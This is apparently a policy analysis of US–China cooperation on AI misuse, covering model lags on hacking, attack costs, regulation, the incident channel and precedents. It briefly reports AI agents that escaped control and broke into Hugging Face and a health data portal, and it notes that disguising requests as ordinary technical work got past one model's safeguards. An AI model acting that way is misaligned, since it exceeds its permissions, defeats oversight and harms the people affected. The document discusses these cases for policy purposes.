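A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results and found that the American model closest in ability to DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale, where 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and the newest American model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

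DeepSeek's own results put its model about two months behind. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A small percentage gap may only mean that the test is too easy to separate the models. This could explain how CAISI found an eight-month gap while China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%.

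For misuse, the lag on dangerous tasks matters more than the lag in general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for the research group Epoch AI.

| Estimate by | Chinese model | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
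| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| NIST, cited by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the lag is growing. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag in hacking seems to have shrunk. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that CAISI's chart of general ability shows a widening gap, while an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could reach nine months because of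 chip controls and the crackdown on distillation.

Single releases also change model rankings. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September on Artificial Analysis' index, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, because it could build sophisticated attacks by itself. That restriction may have done a lot of good for some months, since no downloadable model came close. Then Z.ai released GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's tests on flaws in Chrome's code, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. For that kind of task, one American company's safeguard therefore worked for less than five months. How much the delay helped depends on what defenders fixed in the meantime.

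### How quickly the price falls

Attacks also get cheaper during the lag. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $1,800 after eight months ($10,000 ÷ 13^(8/12)). An attacker who waits that long for a less guarded model may therefore pay less than a fifth of the original price.

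The rate varies a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of a 3.23-fold annual fall on one mathematics benchmark and 24.5-fold on another. Epoch's earlier work on token prices gave anything from 10-fold to 1,000-fold. The same $10,000 task would cost:

| Annual fall | After 4 months | After 8 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | $6,800 | $4,600 | $3,100 |
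| 13-fold | $4,300 | $1,800 | $770 |
| 1,000-fold | $1,000 | $100 | $10 |

Some direct evidence comes from hacking tests. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which performed about as well on short hacking tasks five months later. On the tasks both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. In another of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack. The attack took eight hours of model time, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40.

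Costs on a benchmark may still be a poor guide to the money, time and risk involved in a real crime. In AISI's simulated networks, nobody fights back and tripping an alarm has no consequences, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time. A real intruder who trips an alarm may lose access or go to prison. The tester also learns from the benchmark whether the model succeeded, while someone following an AI-written plan for growing a virus might waste months before learning that it was wrong.

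AI may also be a small part of a project's budget. If a project needs $100,000 of laboratory work and $10,000 of AI, cutting the AI cost to $1,800 lowers the total by only about 7%. The same price cut would save a much larger share in phishing, where writing and personalising the messages is much of the work. Falling AI prices probably matter a great deal for mass fraud and much less for biological weapons, where the obstacle is hands-on skill.

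### What each government already requires

China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that the rules apply when a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China. Some services must pass a security assessment and file with regulators before launch. After launch, providers must control content, protect users and label AI-generated material. Regulators can also inspect the training data and algorithms.

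China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from a national standards committee, covers more worrying behaviour, including models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves. It also recommends that developers check safety during training. But it is only guidance, and it gives outside evaluators no legal right to stay inside a laboratory and watch a model being trained.

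China's binding rules are weakest for open-weight models, which matter most here. Zhao pointed out that publishing weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. A Chinese company could therefore face strict duties for its chatbot and much looser ones for a downloadable model with the same abilities.

The American approach relies more on companies' consent. An executive order signed by July 2026 set up a framework for AI companies to work with the government to manage their models' risks, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). The paper also notes that the US places no restrictions on open-weight models. The White House's AI plan encourages them for their "geostrategic value".

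The US government can still act quickly against a particular closed model. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable 5 from public use. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. The same order would not have affected a copy of an open-weight model already on a foreign server.

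Neither China nor the US has a comprehensive national requirement for companies to tell the public when something goes wrong. A Chinese measure from 2025 requires them to report serious cybersecurity incidents, but only to the authorities, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*.

Either government could tighten its rules without a deal. In the invented example, China's move from 60% to 95% protects both Chinese people and Americans, even if the US does nothing in return. The country with the weaker safeguards has more to gain from improving them.

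Some people in China seem to see some of this. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that AI could make it easier to find and "weaponize" security flaws. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Apparently no treaty or foreign government required this. The delay doesn't seem to have been enough, given what Irregular and Anthropic found afterwards.

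Self-interest can't fully replace coordination, because a developer gets the customers and prestige from an open release while other people bear most of the harm. Governments also want protection from different things. Chen's warning covered political and ideological security, including deepfakes that spread "political rumors", and a filter designed for that purpose could censor a lot of speech without blocking questions about pathogens.

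A government's incentive to tighten safeguards also depends on what it expects others to do. If a third supplier keeps blocking only 60% of requests, China gains nothing against a determined attacker by blocking 95%. It has a much better reason to adopt stricter safeguards if it expects the others to do the same, which is the main argument for common guidelines.

### What the two countries can't control

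If both governments adopted identical, strict safeguards tomorrow, everyone who had downloaded GLM-5.3 would still have it. AISI calls the risk from releasing a dangerous model's weights "persistent and irreversible". New rules could only prevent the release of more capable models.

One country's safeguards could still protect people a lot. GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, completed nine of ten in a different assessment. If that difference is roughly right, many serious attacks are still beyond the best downloadable models, and safeguards on closed models can keep those attacks out of most criminals' reach. This argument weakens as downloadable models improve.

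The United States also produces open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, which CAISI included in its 2025 comparison. An agreement that restricted only Chinese releases would leave American ones available, and Beijing would have good reason to reject it. MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to see pressure over open models as a backdoor way of holding back its companies. Restrictions would also hurt ordinary users. AISI notes that people can run these models without sending data to a provider, adapt them to particular jobs and use them for safety research.

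Developers in other countries could also fill the gap by modifying a model that someone else has published. The Decoder reported that the American company Cursor built its coding model on top of a Chinese open-weight one. A company in a third country could do the same and leave out the safeguards.

For many crimes, offenders no longer need to seek out the country with weaker safeguards, because they can run capable open models on their own computers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. A scammer can write a convincing message with an even weaker model. Perfect safeguards on frontier models would not stop most of the fraud and sexual abuse recorded so far, so the main reason to have them is to prevent advanced hacking and biological and chemical attacks.

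Zheng Lefeng judges cooperation between the two countries necessary but insufficient, which fits this evidence fairly well. In a reply to Chan, Zheng compares AI with nuclear weapons. Governments kept nuclear weapons from terrorists partly by controlling scarce materials and by making each state responsible for the companies and people within its borders. The major powers also agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, since a model is a file that anyone can copy. Zheng would therefore concentrate on preventing the most catastrophic uses rather than try to deny everyone the technology. This would start with understandings between Washington and Beijing, which would then be extended through the United Nations.

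"Necessary" may be slightly too strong, because some protections don't depend on the model. O'Hanlon, in the same collection, suggests screening people who seek advanced tools for making DNA and other genetic material. A supplier that turns away a suspicious customer blocks the attack whether the plan came from Claude, GLM or a textbook. But attackers can try other suppliers too, so screening in one country works best if suppliers elsewhere also screen.

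## What have the two governments agreed, and how would it work?

The United States and China have agreed in writing to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither has published a commitment to keep AI models away from criminals or terrorists, although Bessent said in May that this was the purpose. Officials have described other agreements, mostly in interviews and speeches.

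### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected to American limits on chips. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Joe Biden left office.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement limits only how the two governments use their own weapons, so it does not protect against criminals.

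Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the talks. A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). According to Fudan University (2026), the summit helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks. The introduction to DigiChina's collection of specialists' views, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, however, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

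Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed the channel in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The officials who negotiate tariffs therefore also negotiate AI. That gives the AI talks senior backing, but a trade dispute could interrupt them.

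Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the channel in Washington later that week. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) added that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

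The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on reasonable rules, according to UDN's *川普稱與習近平對AI監管有共識 將合作制定安全規範* ("Trump says he and Xi agree on AI regulation"). That same week he had told the Asia-Pacific summit there that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. He may accept rules written jointly with China but reject global ones. Neither government has published a draft.

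It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US–China AI dialogue takes the stage") reported on 21 November that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but by early December neither government appeared to have published an account of it. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not seem to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. Officials may have met without announcing it. The next chance for an announcement is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year.

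### What is in writing

The two governments published separate but nearly identical accounts of the September agreement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | US text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | "established" | agreed "on the establishment" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" |
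| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" |

The two governments' wording differs only slightly. Under the American wording, an exchange in October would also have met the deadline. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) uses Trump's term "super intelligence", and Washington says both leaders agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "artificial intelligence".

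Neither passage defines an incident, names an office to run the channel or sets a deadline for replying. They also don't mention misuse or non-state actors.

The American fact sheet is much more specific about drugs than about AI misuse. According to the copy in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), China used information from US law enforcement to arrest 21 of its citizens in August for making and distributing chemicals used by illicit drug producers. The fact sheet describes no similar action against people who misuse AI.

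Many of the larger claims about AI rest on what one side said:

| Claimed agreement or aim | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A dialogue and an incident channel | Both governments' September texts |
| Keeping models away from non-state actors | Bessent's interview in May |
| Guarding together against misuse | Xi's remarks to Trump in September |
| Exchanging testing methods | Bessent's speech on 10 November |
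| Keeping AI under human control | China's account of the Shenzhen meeting |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent's interview on 20 November |
| Joint work on reasonable AI rules | Trump's interview after Shenzhen |

The two accounts of Shenzhen agree only in part. China's foreign ministry wrote that both countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide life and death") pointed out that the ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. A statement made in an interview can still guide officials, but it is easier to deny or reinterpret than a published one, and a junior official in either country can't use it to justify an urgent request.

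### From non-state actors to "incidents"

Officials still spoke of keeping models from non-state actors, but the September texts did not include that aim. At the White House, Xi proposed that the two countries "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". That week Bessent wanted both sides to agree on the leading dangers, "whether it's uncontrollable agents, whether it's non-state actors", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, though by then non-state actors were one example among several.

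Escaped AI agents probably explain much of the change. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Australia said another OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent was a likely trigger for an alert.

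The Chinese discussion moved in the same direction. An article from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued for a system for reporting models that escape or run out of control. The article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November?"), cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations.

"Incident" is broad enough to cover crime. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the word could mean an accident during AI research or a deliberate attack using AI. But the change of emphasis affects when people get protection. A protocol that kept a dangerous model from a gang would protect people before an attack, while the incident channel can help only once someone notices something wrong.

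### Common safeguards

Common safeguards would start with a list of tasks that no public model should help with, such as making a virus spread more easily. Officials would define the tasks, and scientists would supply the technical detail. Companies would then train their models to refuse, add filters and check accounts, while regulators or outside testers looked for gaps. With the same safeguards in both countries, an attacker would gain much less by switching to the other country's models.

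Yuyuan Tantian put a shared system for classifying and grading risks first among the subjects for November, because the two sides can't coordinate much if they disagree about what a major risk is. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri proposed extending the talks to what developers must do before they release a system. That would protect people earlier than an alert could, but it would require more of the companies.

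A list of forbidden requests would stop only the least careful criminals, because others would disguise their requests as ordinary technical work. That tactic worked on GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests. A useful common rule would therefore have to restrict the task itself, whatever reason the user gives. Such a rule would also block security teams with a good reason to ask, unless companies could verify them. Neither approach would control models that people had already downloaded.

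Washington may not want such rules. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation might be slow and that California could try some measures first. California can regulate companies that do business there, including most of the leading American AI labs, but it can't make a treaty with China, and Congress could override its rules.

### Information on malicious users

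Chan gives an example of why companies might exchange information. A gang asks an American model to look for weak points in a company's network and a Chinese model to write code that exploits them, so neither developer sees the whole plan. If the American developer shares the server addresses the gang used, the Chinese developer can search its own records for them, close any matching accounts and send back what it finds. Police are needed only to arrest the gang.

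This can stop an attack in progress and make it harder for a banned user to start again elsewhere. It fails when the gang runs an open-weight model on its own computers, because no company has a record to search.

Sharing also has risks that closing an account at home does not. If a list reaches an intelligence service, the service learns which of its own hackers the other country has spotted. A government could also describe a dissident as a malicious user and ask for the person's name. An exchange limited to technical traces of hacking, such as server addresses and samples of malicious code, would reduce that danger but would also lead to fewer arrests.

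The American government would rather have AI laboratories regulate themselves. Bessent said the Hugging Face breach was the responsibility of OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents", and that the laboratories could slow down whenever they wanted. The White House accord of September also relies on self-regulation. Companies also have an arrangement to share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

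Self-policing has practical advantages because the companies hold the records and can close an account in minutes without consulting diplomats. But the forum's founders are all American. Seventeen Chinese companies signed separate voluntary commitments in December 2024, but those don't make them part of the American exchange.

Commercial rivalry makes a joint exchange harder. American laboratories detect criminals partly by looking for unusual patterns across many accounts, and they use similar methods to detect distillation. Explaining those methods to a Chinese company they suspect of distillation may help it avoid detection. A neutral body could pass on the warning without the method, but the recipient would have to trust a warning it couldn't fully check.

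A company may also keep an embarrassing failure to itself. Triolo told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, Washington can't warn Beijing about incidents that American laboratories haven't reported, and Beijing has the same problem with Chinese laboratories.

### Testing methods

The two countries could exchange testing methods without either handing over a model. Testers would share how they chose tasks, how many attempts they allowed and how hard they tried to get around the safeguards. The other country's testers could then run the same procedure on their own models, and developers could delay a release or strengthen the model's safeguards if the results were bad.

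CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed about how far DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind the best American models, largely because they had used different tests. A shared testing method could help the two countries agree on whether a particular model can carry out a particular attack, though they would still disagree about who leads.

If Z.ai had known in advance which tests outsiders would run on GLM-5.3, it might have used its two-week delay to fix the weaknesses they later found. But it might also have trained the model to pass those tests and left it vulnerable to similar attacks. Testers therefore have to share the method while keeping some of the questions secret.

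Biology is a difficult subject for such an exchange because a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may itself contain instructions for making one. The governments could share their test methods, such as the size of the control group and the time allowed, without sharing the dangerous tasks. They would then be less sure that their results were comparable.

Even good tests may not prevent harm. At a forum in Hong Kong, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it, according to The Free Press Journal. Tests also do not protect people if a developer releases a model that testing has shown to be dangerous, and the exchange Bessent described does not require anyone to act on the results.

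### The incident channel

Either government could use the incident channel to warn the other of an attack and send enough evidence for the recipient to act. Officials would interpret the warning, and companies or police would do most of the work of stopping the attack. The channel could prevent further damage from an ongoing attack and retaliation against a government that had nothing to do with it.

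Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called the channel a possible step in the right direction. He said that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it wasn't a deliberate attack. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, said the real questions were how the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end". No public statement had answered those questions by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

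A hypothetical case shows why the answers matter. On a Friday in December, a criminal group breaks into an American hospital network, using AI agents to find weak points. The group controls the agents from servers rented in China. By the afternoon, the attack has locked patient records in eight hospitals, and ambulances are taking patients elsewhere.

#### The alert

The hospitals call the FBI, whose investigators trace the commands to the Chinese servers. They then know which machines the attackers are using but not who is renting them. The renter could be a gang in a third country, a Chinese contractor or a government.

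Washington first has to decide whether this is an AI incident. Ordinary ransomware can also lock a hospital's records, and investigators may need days to establish whether AI was involved. EconoTimes paraphrased Bessent as saying that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents "involving its models". A narrow reading would exclude this case, because the American government is reporting an attack on its own country and may not know whose model the gang used.

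The threshold also determines when the alert goes out. Chan told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, and gave the example of an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Under that threshold, Washington could send an alert only after a hospital was in trouble. Triolo's example, unauthorised access by an autonomous agent, would allow a warning as soon as someone noticed the break-in. An earlier alert protects patients better, but a threshold that low could produce many false alarms and lead officials to ignore the channel.

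Under a workable rule, technical staff might exchange routine warnings about suspicious servers, while threats to life would go to senior officials immediately. Sisson proposes that the most serious cases, such as an attack on nuclear command systems, reach both leaders quickly.

If Washington uses the channel to report an attack, it could send the server addresses, the times of the commands and a sample of the malicious code, which may be enough for the Chinese side to act. American officials would probably leave out how intelligence agencies had traced the attack. Triolo said whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

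#### The reply

The two governments have not publicly said who should receive an alert about AI misuse. An alert sent from Washington on a Friday evening would reach Beijing on Saturday morning, and somebody on duty there would have to understand the evidence and know which police force or regulator can order the hosting company to act. Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the dialogue for China, but his trade staff can't be expected to inspect a server. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, perhaps within existing AI safety institutions.

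Beijing then has to decide whether to help, and how much. The best immediate reply would be to confirm receipt, copy the servers' contents, and then disconnect the servers. Copying should come first because a server may hold the keys that unlock the patient records, and shutting it down could destroy those keys.

Chinese officials would also want to know whether one of their own agencies or contractors was involved. They have good reason to help if the group is a criminal gang, but if the servers belong to a contractor like i-Soon, helping could expose a government operation, and denying everything may be easier. Under the September texts, neither government has a published duty to answer the other. Yuyuan Tantian argued for rules on which events to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what happens when a side doesn't comply.

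#### The decision after the reply

A reply with useful evidence would give Washington a reason to treat the case as a crime. The records might show that someone in a third country rented the servers with a stolen card, and American police could use that information to investigate further.

Silence is harder to interpret. Suppose American officials start with a 20% suspicion that the Chinese government is behind the attack. If nobody reliably staffs the channel, even an innocent government might fail to answer 60% of the time, and a guilty one 90% of the time. After hearing nothing, the officials should raise their suspicion to:

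(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 27%.

Now suppose both countries staff the channel day and night and have promised to answer within two hours. An innocent government would miss the deadline perhaps 5% of the time. A guilty one might do so 50% of the time, since it could also reply with a denial. Silence would then raise the suspicion to:

(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 71%.

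These probabilities are invented, but they show that a duty to respond would turn silence, from which Washington can otherwise infer very little, into strong evidence of guilt. It would also make a missed message more dangerous, because officials may mistake the lack of a reply for guilt. The rule would therefore need a backup contact and regular practice calls.

A working phone line doesn't guarantee a conversation. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an essay by staff at the Institute for Security and Technology, similarly argues in its title that the two governments "need a habit of talking" before a crisis.

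Even a perfect reply would leave much of the hospitals' problem unsolved, because the gang could rent servers in another country within hours and the hospitals would still need clean backups. The channel would help patients most in the first hours, when disconnecting the right machines could keep the attack from reaching more hospitals. It would also help everyone else by making Washington less likely to retaliate against Beijing for a crime it didn't commit.

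The rules would have to apply to both governments. If a gang attacked a hospital in Shanghai through servers in Virginia, Chinese officials would expect American officials to respond just as quickly. American police may need a court order before they can seize a company's server, so before American officials promise anything, they should check what they can lawfully do within two hours.

### How ambitious should the talks be?

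Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander favour technical exchange without negotiation. Experts from the two countries would compare risks and safety methods, and neither government would have to make a concession. The main advantage is that these meetings could continue while diplomats argued about chips, a subject that contributed to the failure of the Geneva talks. This approach suits work on testing methods fairly well, but it would help the hospital less, because a scientist usually can't order a hosting company to disconnect a server.

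Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, prefers parallel action, in which each country adopts safeguards for its own reasons. Neither would have to verify the other's compliance with a treaty or wait for the other to act. The approach is weaker for open-weight models, because a government might not restrict them for its own sake alone.

Scott Singer, also at Carnegie, would focus talks narrowly on extreme risks. Officials have limited time, and the two countries' interests probably overlap most on these risks, since both would suffer in a pandemic. Someone who accepts the higher forecasts of pandemic risk should find this approach attractive. It would leave most fraud and sexual abuse to domestic police and companies.

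Triolo puts crisis management first and would add red lines, meaning uses or behaviour of AI that neither government would allow. Crisis management is closest to what the two countries have agreed, but the hospital case shows how much work remains. Red lines require more, because the two sides have to agree on what counts as crossing one and what happens afterwards.

Some Chinese experts might accept a narrow red line. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, told the Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. A red line based on his remarks would cover an AI agent that escaped human control but not a model that followed a criminal's instructions. At the same forum, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese research institute on AI strategy, urged the two countries to align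 their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones they must report. That seems more achievable than a ban.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the current relationship could support. The US is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives both sides a reason to avoid limits. Chan thinks the US lead helps in one respect, because Trump's confidence in it makes him more willing to approve talks. Chan still thinks a "grand bargain" or an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

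These proposals are more compatible than they sound. Experts can compare tests while diplomats run an incident channel, and neither activity prevents a country from tightening its own rules. The main disagreement is over which proposals deserve scarce political attention. McGuire's doubts are a much stronger argument against a treaty than against naming a duty officer. A named office, a threshold and a deadline for replying would help the hospital more than another general statement about human control, and neither country would have to slow its AI development.

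## How well has US–China cooperation on shared threats worked before?

The United States and China have made deals on hacking and drugs, and their police forces have recently worked together against online scams. Each effort produced visible results, such as a new law or arrests, but it is much harder to show that any of them made people safer. US work with Russia on nuclear security has a better record, partly because uranium is easier to track than software.

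### Commercial hacking

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to help its companies compete. The promise did not cover spying for national security. The two governments also agreed to set up a hotline and to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with cybercrime, which makes the deal a forerunner of the 2026 incident channel.

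The American security company FireEye counted network intrusions to check whether the promise was being kept. *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 262 intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, including 182 at American organisations. It attributes them to 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. FireEye found more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). That is a fall of more than 90%, but it began before the agreement.

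| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2014 | US prosecutors indict five Chinese military officers for hacking companies |
| Mid-2014 | Intrusions begin to fall |
| Summer 2015 | Washington prepares sanctions, and intrusions fall fastest |
| September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce the agreement |
| December 2015 | China moves its military hackers into a new force |
| May 2016 | FireEye counts fewer than five intrusions |

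China's military reorganisation is the main rival explanation for the decline in hacking. The new force was created after most of the decline, but Xi had begun centralising control of cyber policy in early 2014 and was already punishing officers who used state resources for private gain. FireEye concluded that the agreement was only one of several changes, along with Xi's reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure.

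The threat of sanctions fits the events of 2015 better. Segal and Laskai describe in *A New Old Threat* how sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington, and how Beijing sent a senior official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate. NDTV reported that the steepest drop in Chinese hacking came in the run-up to the agreement. American pressure probably sped up a decline that was already under way, and it also led to the agreement.

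The decline may also have been smaller than it appeared. FireEye mostly saw break-ins at its own customers, and the blog emptywheel pointed out that recent figures might rise as companies discovered old intrusions. Segal and Laskai suggest that China may have moved the hacking from easily detected military units to more skilled hackers at its Ministry of State Security. They also note that Chinese attacks increased elsewhere, particularly in Southeast Asia. FireEye saw one group switch from attacking American organisations to breaking into ones in Taiwan, India and Japan.

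American officials later accused China of breaking its promise. In November 2017 prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security firm, Boyusec, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble. According to Asia Times, a US government trade report concluded in March 2018 that China was still hacking American companies to steal commercial secrets. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, but also that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since it was made, Reuters reported.

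Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of hacking. Beijing may never have meant to stop, only to avoid getting caught. Or it may have seen little reason to keep its promise once Washington had imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. If the first explanation is right, an AI deal needs better ways to detect cheating. If the second is right, even a sincere promise may not survive a trade war.

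The 2015 deal is an imperfect guide because its famous promise about theft covered hackers whom the governments employed or supported. A government can order its own hackers to stop, but it has to find criminals first. However, it gives up much less by stopping a criminal than by stopping a useful spy. The deal's promise to help with cybercrime is therefore a closer precedent, but FireEye's count provides very little evidence about whether that part worked.

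### Fentanyl

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid so strong that a few milligrams can kill. Chinese suppliers used to mail it directly to American buyers. China banned particular versions, but chemists could alter the molecule and sell the result legally. Xi promised Trump in December 2018 to control fentanyl drugs as a class, and the ban took effect in May 2019. It covers substances that share fentanyl's basic structure, including versions that nobody has made yet.

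China kept this promise, and US agencies afterwards found very little finished fentanyl coming directly from China. But Chinese companies sold the ingredients, known as precursor chemicals, to Mexican gangs, who made the drug and smuggled it into the United States. American deaths from synthetic opioids rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 71,000 in 2021.

The ban may still have helped. Mexican gangs were already making fentanyl, the pandemic disrupted treatment, and deaths might have risen further if direct shipments had continued. But the rise in deaths shows that counting shipments from China was a poor way to measure Americans' safety.

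AI safeguards could have the same problem. A safeguard that covers a whole class of tasks, as China's ban covers a class of drugs, can still fail if an attacker asks for help with harmless-looking parts of a task and combines the results elsewhere.

China suspended counter-narcotics talks and several military channels with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The drug talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in November 2023, and China placed controls on three more drug precursors in September 2024.

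Trump then made the issue part of the trade dispute by imposing a tariff on Chinese goods, which reached 20% in March 2025. Under a deal that took effect in November 2025, he halved this tariff and China restricted exports of 13 chemicals to North America. China made 21 arrests in August 2026 using information from American police, so the renewed cooperation seems to have had some practical effect.

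Overdose deaths have fallen a lot, but mostly before that deal. They peaked at nearly 110,000 in 2022, fell slightly in 2023 and dropped by 27% in 2024, according to Fortune (2026). CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) gives provisional totals of 81,313 for 2024 and 69,973 for 2025. Nearly three-quarters of the fall from the peak therefore came before 2025, and the November deal applied for less than two months of that year.

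Better access to naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, and more treatment may explain part of the fall in deaths. Another possible reason is that many of the people most at risk had already died. Some drug researchers suspect that fentanyl became scarcer, possibly because of Chinese action on precursors. If Chinese action did reduce the supply, the cooperation that resumed in late 2023 deserves some of the credit.

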